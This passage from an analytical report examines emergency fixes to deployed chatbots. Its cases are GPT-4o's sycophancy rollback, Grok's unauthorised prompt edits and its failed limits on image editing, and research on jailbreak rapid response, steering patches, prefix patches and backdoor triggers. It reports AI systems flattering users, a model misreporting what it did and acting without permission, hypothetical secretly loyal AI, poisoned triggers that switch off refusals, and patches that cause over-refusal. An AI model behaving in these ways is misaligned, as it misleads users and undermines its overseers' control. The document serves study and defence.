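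According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in production, so the rollback did not give users exactly what they had in March. The withdrawn update had also changed when ChatGPT saved memories about its users. OpenAI did not say what happened to memories saved during the few days the update was live, though it had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. These risks are small compared with those of newly trained weights, but a developer should check for them.

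The rollback was slower than the prompt edit. OpenAI said it took around 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Replacing the model at once on all the machines that run a service of that size could have caused an outage. The prompt edit was useful mainly as a temporary measure until the rollback was complete.

The larger problem was the March version that OpenAI had restored. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March update. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The March version had passed a review that did not test for sycophancy, so its approval was no evidence that it was free of sycophancy. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, raised the same doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed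 now?* soon after the rollback.

Going back to March was still a sensible first step, because the newer version was worse and the older one was ready. But a developer that has just discovered a missing test should run it on the version it restores, and treat that version as provisional until it passes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. The investigation does not link each case to a version of the model, so we cannot tell from it how many a longer rollback might have prevented.

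OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users found the new model cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after GPT-5's troubled launch, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported. Bringing back an old model can therefore undo a safety improvement, particularly when users liked the behavior that the new model corrected.

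### OpenAI's account as a retrospective review

OpenAI published a fuller account four days after starting the rollback. In it, the company explained how it trains and tests updates, identified a likely cause, and admitted that managers had set aside the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), who had found the first post thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. Lambert expected people to cite the second post as one of the best descriptions of how a leading developer decides to release a model.

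Nearly all of this concerns the original update, which was a normal change. OpenAI gave the two emergency measures a couple of sentences and wrote almost nothing about the decision to treat the problem as an emergency. Complaints began soon after the release, but OpenAI did not say why it waited until Sunday night to act, or whether it considered withdrawing the update on Saturday. It also described the restored version as more balanced without mentioning that this version was sycophantic too.

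OpenAI's account of the original decision is also incomplete. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, and it disclosed that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But it was reporters who revealed that the update made people more likely to return daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy in this particular version. OpenAI employees wrote the review, and as far as the company disclosed, no outsider checked it before publication. Unlike CrowdStrike, OpenAI gave no dates for its remedies, so outsiders could not tell when one was overdue.

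### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. In its August 2025 results, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the test relied on a similar score, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to score well on that measure. In May, OpenAI had said that its research on emotional reliance on the chatbot was not yet part of its release process. It added tests for this in October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

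The most important promise was to let bad behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good. In early 2025, a bad score for deception would mostly have been used to track progress. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

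This is good evidence that the rule has changed, but Astra's faults were the kind that annoy customers. Sycophancy pleases many of them, so blocking a flattering model means losing users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. There is no public case yet of OpenAI withholding an update that users preferred.

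OpenAI has been less consistent about describing known limitations when it announces an update. It did so in June 2025 for a new version of ChatGPT's voice, warning of odd changes in pitch and occasional gibberish. The notes for updates to its default chat models in March and May 2026 describe improvements in style and accuracy but no faults in the models' behaviour. The October 2026 entry for GPT-6.1 Terra in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covers who can use the model and where, but not how it might misbehave. OpenAI had also said it would sometimes invite volunteers to test an update before release. Its model release notes up to May 2026 do not mention any such tests, though it may have run them without announcing them.

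### Later corrections

On 6 June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an o4-mini update that it had released less than a week earlier. The update to this smaller model was meant to improve the length of its answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected more content flags. In this case, the monitoring tracked the relevant problem, so OpenAI did not depend on users publicly mocking the model to detect it. OpenAI explained the rollback in one sentence and did not say what the flagged content was.

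A mistake in a setting, much less noticeable than flattery, lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two levels and accidentally reduced it at a third, which users choose for more thorough answers. OpenAI restored that level on 4 February, 25 days later.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reviews a more trivial fault more fully. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward score meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. As with GPT-4o, a reward had changed behaviour that nobody meant it to affect.

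OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees noticed the new model mentioning goblins, the company added an instruction against it to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The April 2025 prompt edit only had to work until OpenAI finished rolling back GPT-4o, but GPT-5.5 had no earlier version without the habit, so the instruction had to replace retraining.

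## Grok, 2025 and 2026: prompt changes outside review and hurried corrections

In April 2025 OpenAI edited a system prompt to counteract a fault in its model. Three times that year, the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, were themselves the fault. Grok replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. In February an employee told Grok to ignore certain sources, and in May someone told it to raise a political subject. In July an update brought back old instructions, and Grok praised Hitler. xAI did not describe the February and May changes as emergency fixes, but they show what one person can do when changes reach the live service quickly and nothing enforces a second approval.

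### February 2025: an instruction to ignore certain sources

A few days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation. The reasoning Grok displayed before answering included a reference to an instruction not to mention Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch reproduced this once (*Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump*, 2025), but by Sunday morning, 23 February, Grok was mentioning Trump again. The system prompt, which xAI left visible to users, had contained the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

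Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said an employee had pushed the change to the prompt, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and supposedly hadn't absorbed xAI's culture yet. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out but did not say when the employee had added it, so outsiders don't know how long it was live.

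The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that reviewers had reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. If so, xAI did have a review, but a second person's approval offers little protection if that person accepts a bundle of changes without reading each one.

Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, because the prompt was public and users had caught the mistake. But they probably caught it quickly because it concerned two of the most famous people in the world, and an instruction to protect an obscure supplier could have gone unnoticed for months.

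xAI also made a genuine emergency fix that week. Users had shared screenshots in which Grok named Trump or Musk as deserving the death penalty. As The Decoder reports, xAI quickly added an instruction that stopped Grok commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. To a colleague glancing at the prompt, the authorised line and the unauthorised one would have looked much alike, since each stopped Grok giving embarrassing answers about Musk and Trump. The employee may even have thought of the second as the same kind of repair.

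### May 2025: an instruction to raise a political subject

On 14 May, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a supposed campaign of killing against white farmers for which there is no evidence. It brought this up in reply to questions about baseball salaries, a picture of a dog and HBO's name changes. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours. Users and reporters noticed because the replies were public and absurd. Someone then deleted many of them, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

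VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement that xAI eventually posted. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had circumvented xAI's existing code review process for prompt changes, but the company did not explain how.

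xAI didn't identify the person who made the change or say what happened to them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* attributes the change to a staff member acting alone. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had shared a misleading post about murdered farmers the day before, but admitted in *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* that it had no proof.

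Whoever changed the prompt could publish it without the approval that xAI's rules required, so the review depended on employees choosing to use it. Such a rule works reasonably well against carelessness, but someone who expects a reviewer to say no can skip the review.

The instruction may also have affected a subject it did not mention. On 15 May, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the altered prompt had told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives generally, and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust. The evidence is weak because the supposed text of the prompt came from Grok itself.

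### July 2025: old instructions return

xAI updated Grok's published prompt over the weekend of 4 July. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts, the new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler".

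xAI blamed a different change, in a statement that the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reposts. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code that ran before a request reached the model. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was already using. xAI removed lines experimentally to see which mattered, and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, keeping things engaging. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore joined in.

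xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, 16 hours after the update. Its engineers deleted the old instructions and then replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone. That was a sensible test for an emergency fix, although it covered only the failures that people had already seen.

xAI also described its usual testing, in which staff evaluate a new model alone and then connected to Grok's account on X, with its prompt and tools. The statement does not make clear whether the code update went through these tests. Like CrowdStrike's faulty file, it changed how the main product behaved without being a new version of that product.

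According to The Decoder, after the shutdown xAI temporarily withdrew the published prompt that invited politically incorrect answers, issued new instructions on 11 July, and on 15 July restored an earlier version that allowed such answers again. The withdrawal suggests that xAI thought the prompt might have contributed to the problem, although the company later blamed three other lines. Outsiders cannot determine how much the withdrawn prompt and those lines each contributed.

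Meanwhile xAI had released Grok 4. When people asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's. It also told people that its surname was MechaHitler, a joke it had found online. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt on 15 July to stop both, having noted in an earlier revision that a fix to the model itself was "in the works". One new instruction told Grok not to search the web for information about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording had left a gap. Willison (2025), who followed the edits in xAI's public repository, noted the addition.

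### January 2026: repairs that left other routes open

At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images of men, women or children. This could happen without anyone bypassing a review. The problems arose in the repairs, which xAI and X (by then part of the same company) made under pressure from victims and several governments.

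They first promised to address the problem at the start of January, but heise online's *X fails to intervene* reported that people could still make the images a day later, on 3 January. On 9 January, Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Many news outlets reported this as fact, but Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed The Verge's finding that people who didn't pay could still edit images. X seemed to have restricted requests made in replies to Grok but left other ways of editing open.

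Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that X announced a seemingly more thorough measure on 14 January. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users including subscribers. It would also block users from generating such images in places where doing so is illegal. The same day, Musk publicly asked whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation.

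On 15 January, about a day after X's announcement, staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in photographs, according to Matthews (2026). Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics could do it on Grok's separate website, which the announcement had not mentioned. X could fairly reply that it had promised changes only to the Grok account on X. But according to TechSpot, The Verge had also succeeded through X's own apps and website, using a free account in the UK, where X had said it was blocking such images to comply with the law and the government had already claimed vindication.

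Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok more systematically. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that it still made such images even when the reporters explained that the person in the photograph had not consented. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one. The drop may reflect some improvement, but with so few prompts it could also be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so xAI's aim was achievable.

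A male reporter for The Verge later uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok readily undressed him in the app, on X and on the website, which did not require an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* concluded that xAI had perhaps fixed the problem only for women, though Reuters' results make even that doubtful.

X could have found most of these gaps by testing the same few requests in every app and website, with free and paid accounts, before announcing each measure. In July 2025 xAI replayed the posts that had caused trouble and switched off Grok's replies while it worked. In January 2026 it left image editing running and restricted it step by step, so each gap remained open to the public until somebody reported it.

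The UK's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed the 14 January measures but reasonably kept open the formal investigation it had begun two days earlier, since it had only X's word that the measures worked. Ofcom will also examine whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

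### Whether xAI's remedies worked

After the May episode, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Within eight weeks of that announcement, Grok was producing answers that praised Hitler.

The published prompts did not always match those in use. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) points out that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the entire published history. This is consistent with xAI's account that the line came from old code, not the prompt file, but someone who read every published version would have had no warning. xAI also updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic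 publication would still have missed the July instructions unless it included the full text that the model received.

Publishing the prompts still helped outsiders test the effects of xAI's changes. Reporters at The New York Times gave Grok old versions of the prompt and asked it 41 political questions under each. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's changes up to 11 July had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Without the published prompts, the reporters would have had to rely on screenshots of old answers.

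The checks on employees are harder to judge. No one has reported another case of an xAI employee acting alone to change Grok's prompt, but outsiders learned of the first two only because users noticed them. The July update changed what Grok was told without anyone editing the prompt, so a rule about prompt edits might not have applied to it. A better rule would cover anything that can alter the instructions the model receives.

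Monitoring did not stop the July posts from spreading. xAI noticed them in the morning but left Grok running until after three in the afternoon. There may have been little to see overnight, because Grok needed a provocative thread to prompt such posts. By January 2026, newspapers and governments were describing the images daily, so detection was no longer the problem. A monitoring team can do little without the authority to switch a feature off.

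### How an insider could misuse an emergency

An employee who wants a model to favour a politician, a company or their own interests could use an emergency to get the change through. When a jailbreak needs an urgent repair, fewer colleagues look at the change, they expect it to be hurried, and refusing it leaves the jailbreak live. An employee with the power to declare an emergency can create these conditions at will, while others may wait for a real emergency and add their change to the repair. A retrospective review might miss the addition because it will probably concentrate on whether the repair stopped the jailbreak, which the repair may have done.

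A developer that enforces approval for normal changes has to do something similar for urgent ones. Otherwise, as its normal process gets stricter, the emergency route becomes the easier way for insiders to make unapproved changes. The people who changed Grok's prompt in February and May never claimed an emergency, as far as anyone knows. They didn't need one, because a single employee could evade xAI's ordinary review.

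Enforcing approval of prompt changes also does little to constrain a company's leaders. Musk complained publicly about Grok's answers and promised to fix them, and xAI then changed the prompt. Those changes were the owner's decision, and requiring a second employee's approval would hardly have stopped them. Outsiders could object only because they could see the prompt.

A preference that an insider trains into the weights is harder to find than a line in a prompt. Users found the February line by reading the prompt, and xAI found the July lines by removing instructions and watching what changed. Even a brief retraining can slightly alter a great many of a model's billions of weights, and no single weight contains the instruction to protect somebody. Reviewers can compare the weights before and after, but an honest repair would change them too. They have to look for the preference in the model's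 behaviour, and if it appears only in rare circumstances, they may never ask a question that reveals it.

Grok shows how hard it is to tell from a model's behaviour whether anyone intended it. By April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the main spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some other hidden control, but couldn't establish which, or whether anyone had intended the result. It was also unclear why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions. The official prompt contained no instruction to do so, and Willison thought the model had most likely inferred that it should from Musk's ownership of xAI. Observers discovered the searches because Grok displayed them. If the same deference had been in the weights, with no visible search, they would have had only Grok's answers as evidence.

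*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers what could happen if such a preference were deliberate and the model far more capable. The report calls this a secret loyalty, meaning that the system appears to serve its users or an institution but advances the interests of one person or a small group. The danger grows if governments and armed forces come to rely on AI for work that now needs many people's cooperation, because those people can refuse an illegal order and a secretly loyal system would not. A secretly loyal system that helped build its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them.

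No Grok episode comes close to the possible future that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, but their concern also applies to small repairs. A developer that retrains a model overnight to stop a jailbreak expects its behaviour to change and has little time to find out how. If one person chose the training examples, started the run and approved the result, colleagues might have no reason to look for any purpose beyond stopping the jailbreak. Requiring another person's approval and logging every override would at least let them know whom to ask and which examples to inspect.

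## Experiments on quick jailbreak fixes: what they block and what they break

Outsiders found the gaps in Grok's image restrictions by testing them after each announcement. Researchers have run similar tests in controlled experiments, where they apply a quick fix to a model, then count the harmful requests that still get through and the harmless ones that the model now refuses. Many of the fixes block the attack and most of its close variants. Their side effects are less certain, because most of the experiments test for over-refusal on harmless requests that are unlike the attack.

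### Retraining a classifier from one example

Attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that developers prepare to block each new jailbreak soon after it appears, rather than rely on a defence that withstands everything. The developer watches for jailbreaks, collects a few examples, has a language model write many more like them, and retrains its safety classifier on all of them. Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, used a new classifier to fix a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

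Peng and colleagues showed each defence a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies, in some runs only one. They then attacked again, sometimes applying the same strategy to other harmful requests and sometimes using an altered version that the defence had never seen, as an attacker would after noticing the fix. They measured over-refusal with ordinary questions from WildChat, a public collection of what people have asked ChatGPT.

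They compared five defences, all of which used the extra examples written by the language model.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains further on attacks and harmless questions | Best against altered attacks, with little extra over-refusal |
| Text patterns | A language model writes rules that match the wording of the attacks | Strong against the same strategies, much weaker against altered ones |
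| Simple statistical classifier | Learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Much weaker against altered attacks |
| Classifier with reminders | Sees the five most similar known attacks beside each new request | Held up better than the text patterns when attacks changed |
| Added instruction | Appends a protective sentence to the user's prompt | Gained little from extra examples |

Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones. These are averages over three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. The results for the text patterns show why a fix needs testing on both the original and altered strategies. The patterns also cut the original strategies' success rate more than fifteenfold, so a developer who only replayed the reported attack might have thought them good enough.

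Most of the classifier's advantage came from the generated examples. When the researchers filled the training set with copies of the one real example, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over original and altered strategies. When they made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded. Using a more capable language model to write the variants also helped, but less than generating more of them. This is encouraging for an emergency, because a computer can write a thousand variants while people are still investigating the first report.

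Even at a success rate of 1.3% per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give an attacker a 73% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the hundredth. The low rate gives the most protection when the developer also watches for repeated attempts. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who learn how the response works may design new strategies to get around it.

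The result on harmless questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its overall refusal rate unchanged, and refusals of WildChat questions rose only slightly. But they had used WildChat questions to train the classifier, and they acknowledge that it may partly have learned to recognise that collection. The WildChat questions had also been filtered to remove inappropriate content. A nurse's question about a fatal dose is much closer to a harmful request than most of the questions that remained, so a new block is more likely to catch it.

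Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak before it does serious damage. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer, but only after sending it. This delay may be acceptable if misuse takes a long series of answers, or if attackers tend to try a jailbreak on something minor first. The researchers warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

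Peng and colleagues call for well-defined procedures and automated testing and deployment. These would suit a developer that treats each retraining as a standard change, approved in advance. But as with CrowdStrike's files, one bad update could affect all users. Advance approval is reasonable only if each new classifier must pass a fixed test for over-refusal, and the choice of harmless questions for that test can determine whether a classifier passes.

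### PatchBench: testing the prompts closest to a failure

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test from harmless prompts that closely resemble a harmful one. They argue that a good patch should be a local repair that stops the reported failure and close variants of it without affecting similar harmless requests.

The researchers first needed prompts that drew harmful answers, because a patch has nothing to fix when the model already refuses. They collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, removed duplicates and unsuitable items by hand, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models from four developers. WildGuard, an automated grader, flagged 6,380 answers as harmful. A language model then compared answers in pairs to rank them by harmfulness. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 of them, which gave them 400 verified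 failures. About three quarters concern weapons or cyberattacks, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

For each failure, another language model writes 29 neighbouring prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, which make the same request in different words, in another language, or with altered spelling, capitals or punctuation.
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original.
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse its most alarming words.

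If the original prompt was "How do I make [poison]?", a prompt with the same structure might be "How do I make [soup]?", and one with the same words might be "When did governments ban [poison]?"

The patched model responds to all 30 prompts, including the original, and WildGuard classifies each response as a refusal or not. The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score (HNCS) is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts that the model refuses. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score (BNPS) is the percentage of the 10 harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

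Suppose that before a patch, a model refuses 6 of the 20 harmful prompts and answers all 10 harmless ones. Its HNCS is 30% and its BNPS is 100%. After the patch, it refuses the original prompt and 15 of the 19 variants, which raises its HNCS to 80% (16/20), but it answers only 7 of the harmless prompts, which lowers its BNPS to 70%. The patch blocks ten more harmful prompts and three harmless ones, but it could still do more harm than good in use, because real services receive far more harmless requests than attacks.

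### Four ways of steering a model towards refusal

Canesse and colleagues tested four patches that push a model's activations along a direction associated with refusing. In the formulas below, *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *r* is the refusal direction and *α* is the strength of the push.

- **AST** replaces *h* with *h* + *αr* for every prompt, harmful or not.
- **CAST** makes the same change, but only when the activations match a pattern learned from harmful prompts closely enough to pass a threshold.
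- **AdaSteer** sets the strength separately for each prompt and adds another direction that counteracts refusal when the prompt seems harmless.
- **AlphaSteer** multiplies *h* by a matrix to produce the push. The researchers fit the matrix so that the result is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to *r* for harmful ones.

They applied each patch to one small model from each developer, using that model's own 50 failures. They also ran MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam that researchers often use to check whether a change has damaged a model's general ability. Each cell below gives HNCS, then BNPS, then the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

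| Patch | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 / 0.0 | 32.2 / 99.2 / 0.0 | 31.2 / 97.1 / 0.0 | 18.2 / 98.8 / 0.0 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 / −20.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 / −21.6 | 88.4 / 47.8 / −6.2 | 87.1 / 28.4 / −17.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 / −3.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 / −1.2 | 81.5 / 70.8 / −0.1 | 58.5 / 76.8 / −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 / −2.5 | 77.2 / 96.0 / −11.9 | 88.5 / 65.3 / −5.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 / −4.0 |
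| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 / −4.9 | 73.2 / 95.8 / −10.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 / −2.5 | 65.8 / 94.8 / −10.2 |

Every patch blocked many more harmful prompts but also made the model refuse more harmless ones. CAST on Llama 8B is the most worrying case because the usual check of general ability would have missed the damage. MMLU fell only from 68.28% to 68.21%, while refusals of harmless neighbours rose from about 3 in every 100 to 29. A developer who relied on that check alone would also have released CAST on Gemma 4B, where MMLU fell by half a point and BNPS fell by 22 points.

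AdaSteer showed the opposite pattern on Mistral 7B, which lost nearly 12 points of MMLU but only 3 points of BNPS. The patched model still answered neighbouring harmless prompts, but got more exam questions wrong. BNPS counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a bad one, so it cannot replace a test of general ability.

Methods that refused more harmless prompts did not always block more harmful ones. On Gemma 4B, AST refused about seven in ten harmless prompts that resembled the harmful one, while AdaSteer refused about one in eight and blocked slightly more of the harmful prompts. The kind of harmless prompt refused also varied. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as the harmful one, and seldom those that shared its words. Testing only questions with alarming words would have missed most of these refusals.

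### How far the PatchBench results extend

The four models in the main test have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model probably has. Canesse and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion. The trade-off remained, but the fixes ranked differently. AST had interfered most with harmless prompts on the small models, but on Scout its BNPS was 94.5 and its HNCS was 62.5. AlphaSteer blocked the most harmful prompts on Scout, with an HNCS of 79.7, but its BNPS fell to 74.8, the lowest of the four fixes. A developer therefore can't choose a patch based on its results on another model.

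These patches also had advantages an emergency fix might lack. The researchers used 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts per model for CAST, and they tuned the patches' settings on a separate set of prompts that included the same kinds of neighbours as the final test. Someone patching a new jailbreak overnight would have less time for tuning and might do worse.

The automated grading introduces a smaller error. Three people labelled 202 responses, and WildGuard agreed with their majority label on 92.6% of them. Most of its mistakes came from counting 11 of the 78 refusals as answers, so the true rate of over-refusal was probably slightly higher than measured.

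When GPT-4o wrote the neighbours, the average ranking of the four patches stayed the same, but CAST's BNPS on Llama 8B dropped from 70.8 to 60.6. The researchers call such differences marginal. But a ten-point drop could determine whether a patch passes, so a developer should choose its test prompts before it sees how a particular patch performs.

PatchBench's published results cover steering, not retrained classifiers, so they do not show whether rapid response causes the same over-refusal. But both scores are calculated from a system's answers alone, so anyone with a retrained classifier could compute them.

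### A learned prefix in front of every prompt

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that a developer could send to customers who run their own copies of a model. The patch is a prefix that goes before the user's input, like a system prompt, but it consists of numbers found by training. It is as long as 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The patch doesn't change the model's weights, and customers can undo it by removing the prefix.

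To train the prefix, the developer needs a safer model to copy. The developer first trains the patched model to imitate the safer model's answers, then uses pairs of answers to make the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. For Llama-2-7B, this took about 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 96 for retraining a safer version. These times exclude the work of finding a safer model and deciding what to train on. The patch takes up less than 5 megabytes, and the full model about 13 gigabytes.

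Arif and colleagues trained separate prefixes for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. In the toxicity test, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. With the prefix, this share fell from 99.2% to 12.5% on Llama-2-7B and from 98.3% to 45.8% on Llama-3-8B. A written instruction to generate safe responses reduced it only to 83.1% and 89.1%, respectively.

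The effect on general ability depended on the model. The toxicity patch lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.1 for Llama-3-8B, but by 5.4 points for Aya-23-8B. Aya's accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%, though the subject has no obvious connection to toxic language.

The patch for harmful requests comes closest to a jailbreak fix. Three models that had answered 68% to 70% of harmful requests answered none after the patch, and three kinds of jailbreak that had always worked now always failed. But a model that refused every request would also have answered none of the harmful ones, and Arif and colleagues report neither MMLU scores for this patch nor how often the patched models refused harmless requests.

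The figures for text quality give some reason to suspect that the patched models give a stock response. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model. On all three models, the patched version and the safer reference model have the same perplexity to four decimal places, which could mean that they gave almost identical refusals. A stock refusal is fine when the request is harmful, but only a test with harmless requests could show whether the patched models refuse those too.

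The gender-bias patch produced stock text. One patched model was asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. It described both friends in almost the same words, as sociable, eager to learn and fond of travel. It scored well for bias because it avoided "he" and "she", but it no longer responded to what each sentence was about. An automated grader that checks only for the original fault will count such an answer as a success.

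### When the reported prompt is only a symptom

A user normally reports one bad answer, and a developer can easily mistake the prompt that produced it for the cause. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where that mistake is especially serious. An attacker has tampered with a model's training data so that a secret phrase, the trigger, switches off its refusals. The model behaves normally without the phrase. If the developer teaches it to refuse only the reported request, the trigger can still make the model comply with all the other requests it would otherwise refuse.

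The developer in this experiment has the model's weights, the reported prompt and the harmful answer, but not the poisoned data. It also doesn't know whether a trigger exists, since ordinary weaknesses in safety training can produce the same kind of answer.

Patcher works in two stages. It first calculates how much a small change to each token in the prompt would alter the probability of the harmful answer. Trigger tokens tend to have an unusually large effect, so a clustering program splits the tokens into high-effect and low-effect groups and treats the high-effect group as the suspected trigger. Between 81% and 91% of the tokens selected this way belonged to the trigger.

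The second stage retrains the model with three aims, each of which contributes a term to the quantity that training minimises:

1. Refuse harmful requests, both with and without the suspected trigger.
2. Stay close to the old model's behaviour on harmful requests without the trigger, so as not to weaken its existing resistance to other jailbreaks.
3. Stay close to the old model's behaviour on harmless requests.

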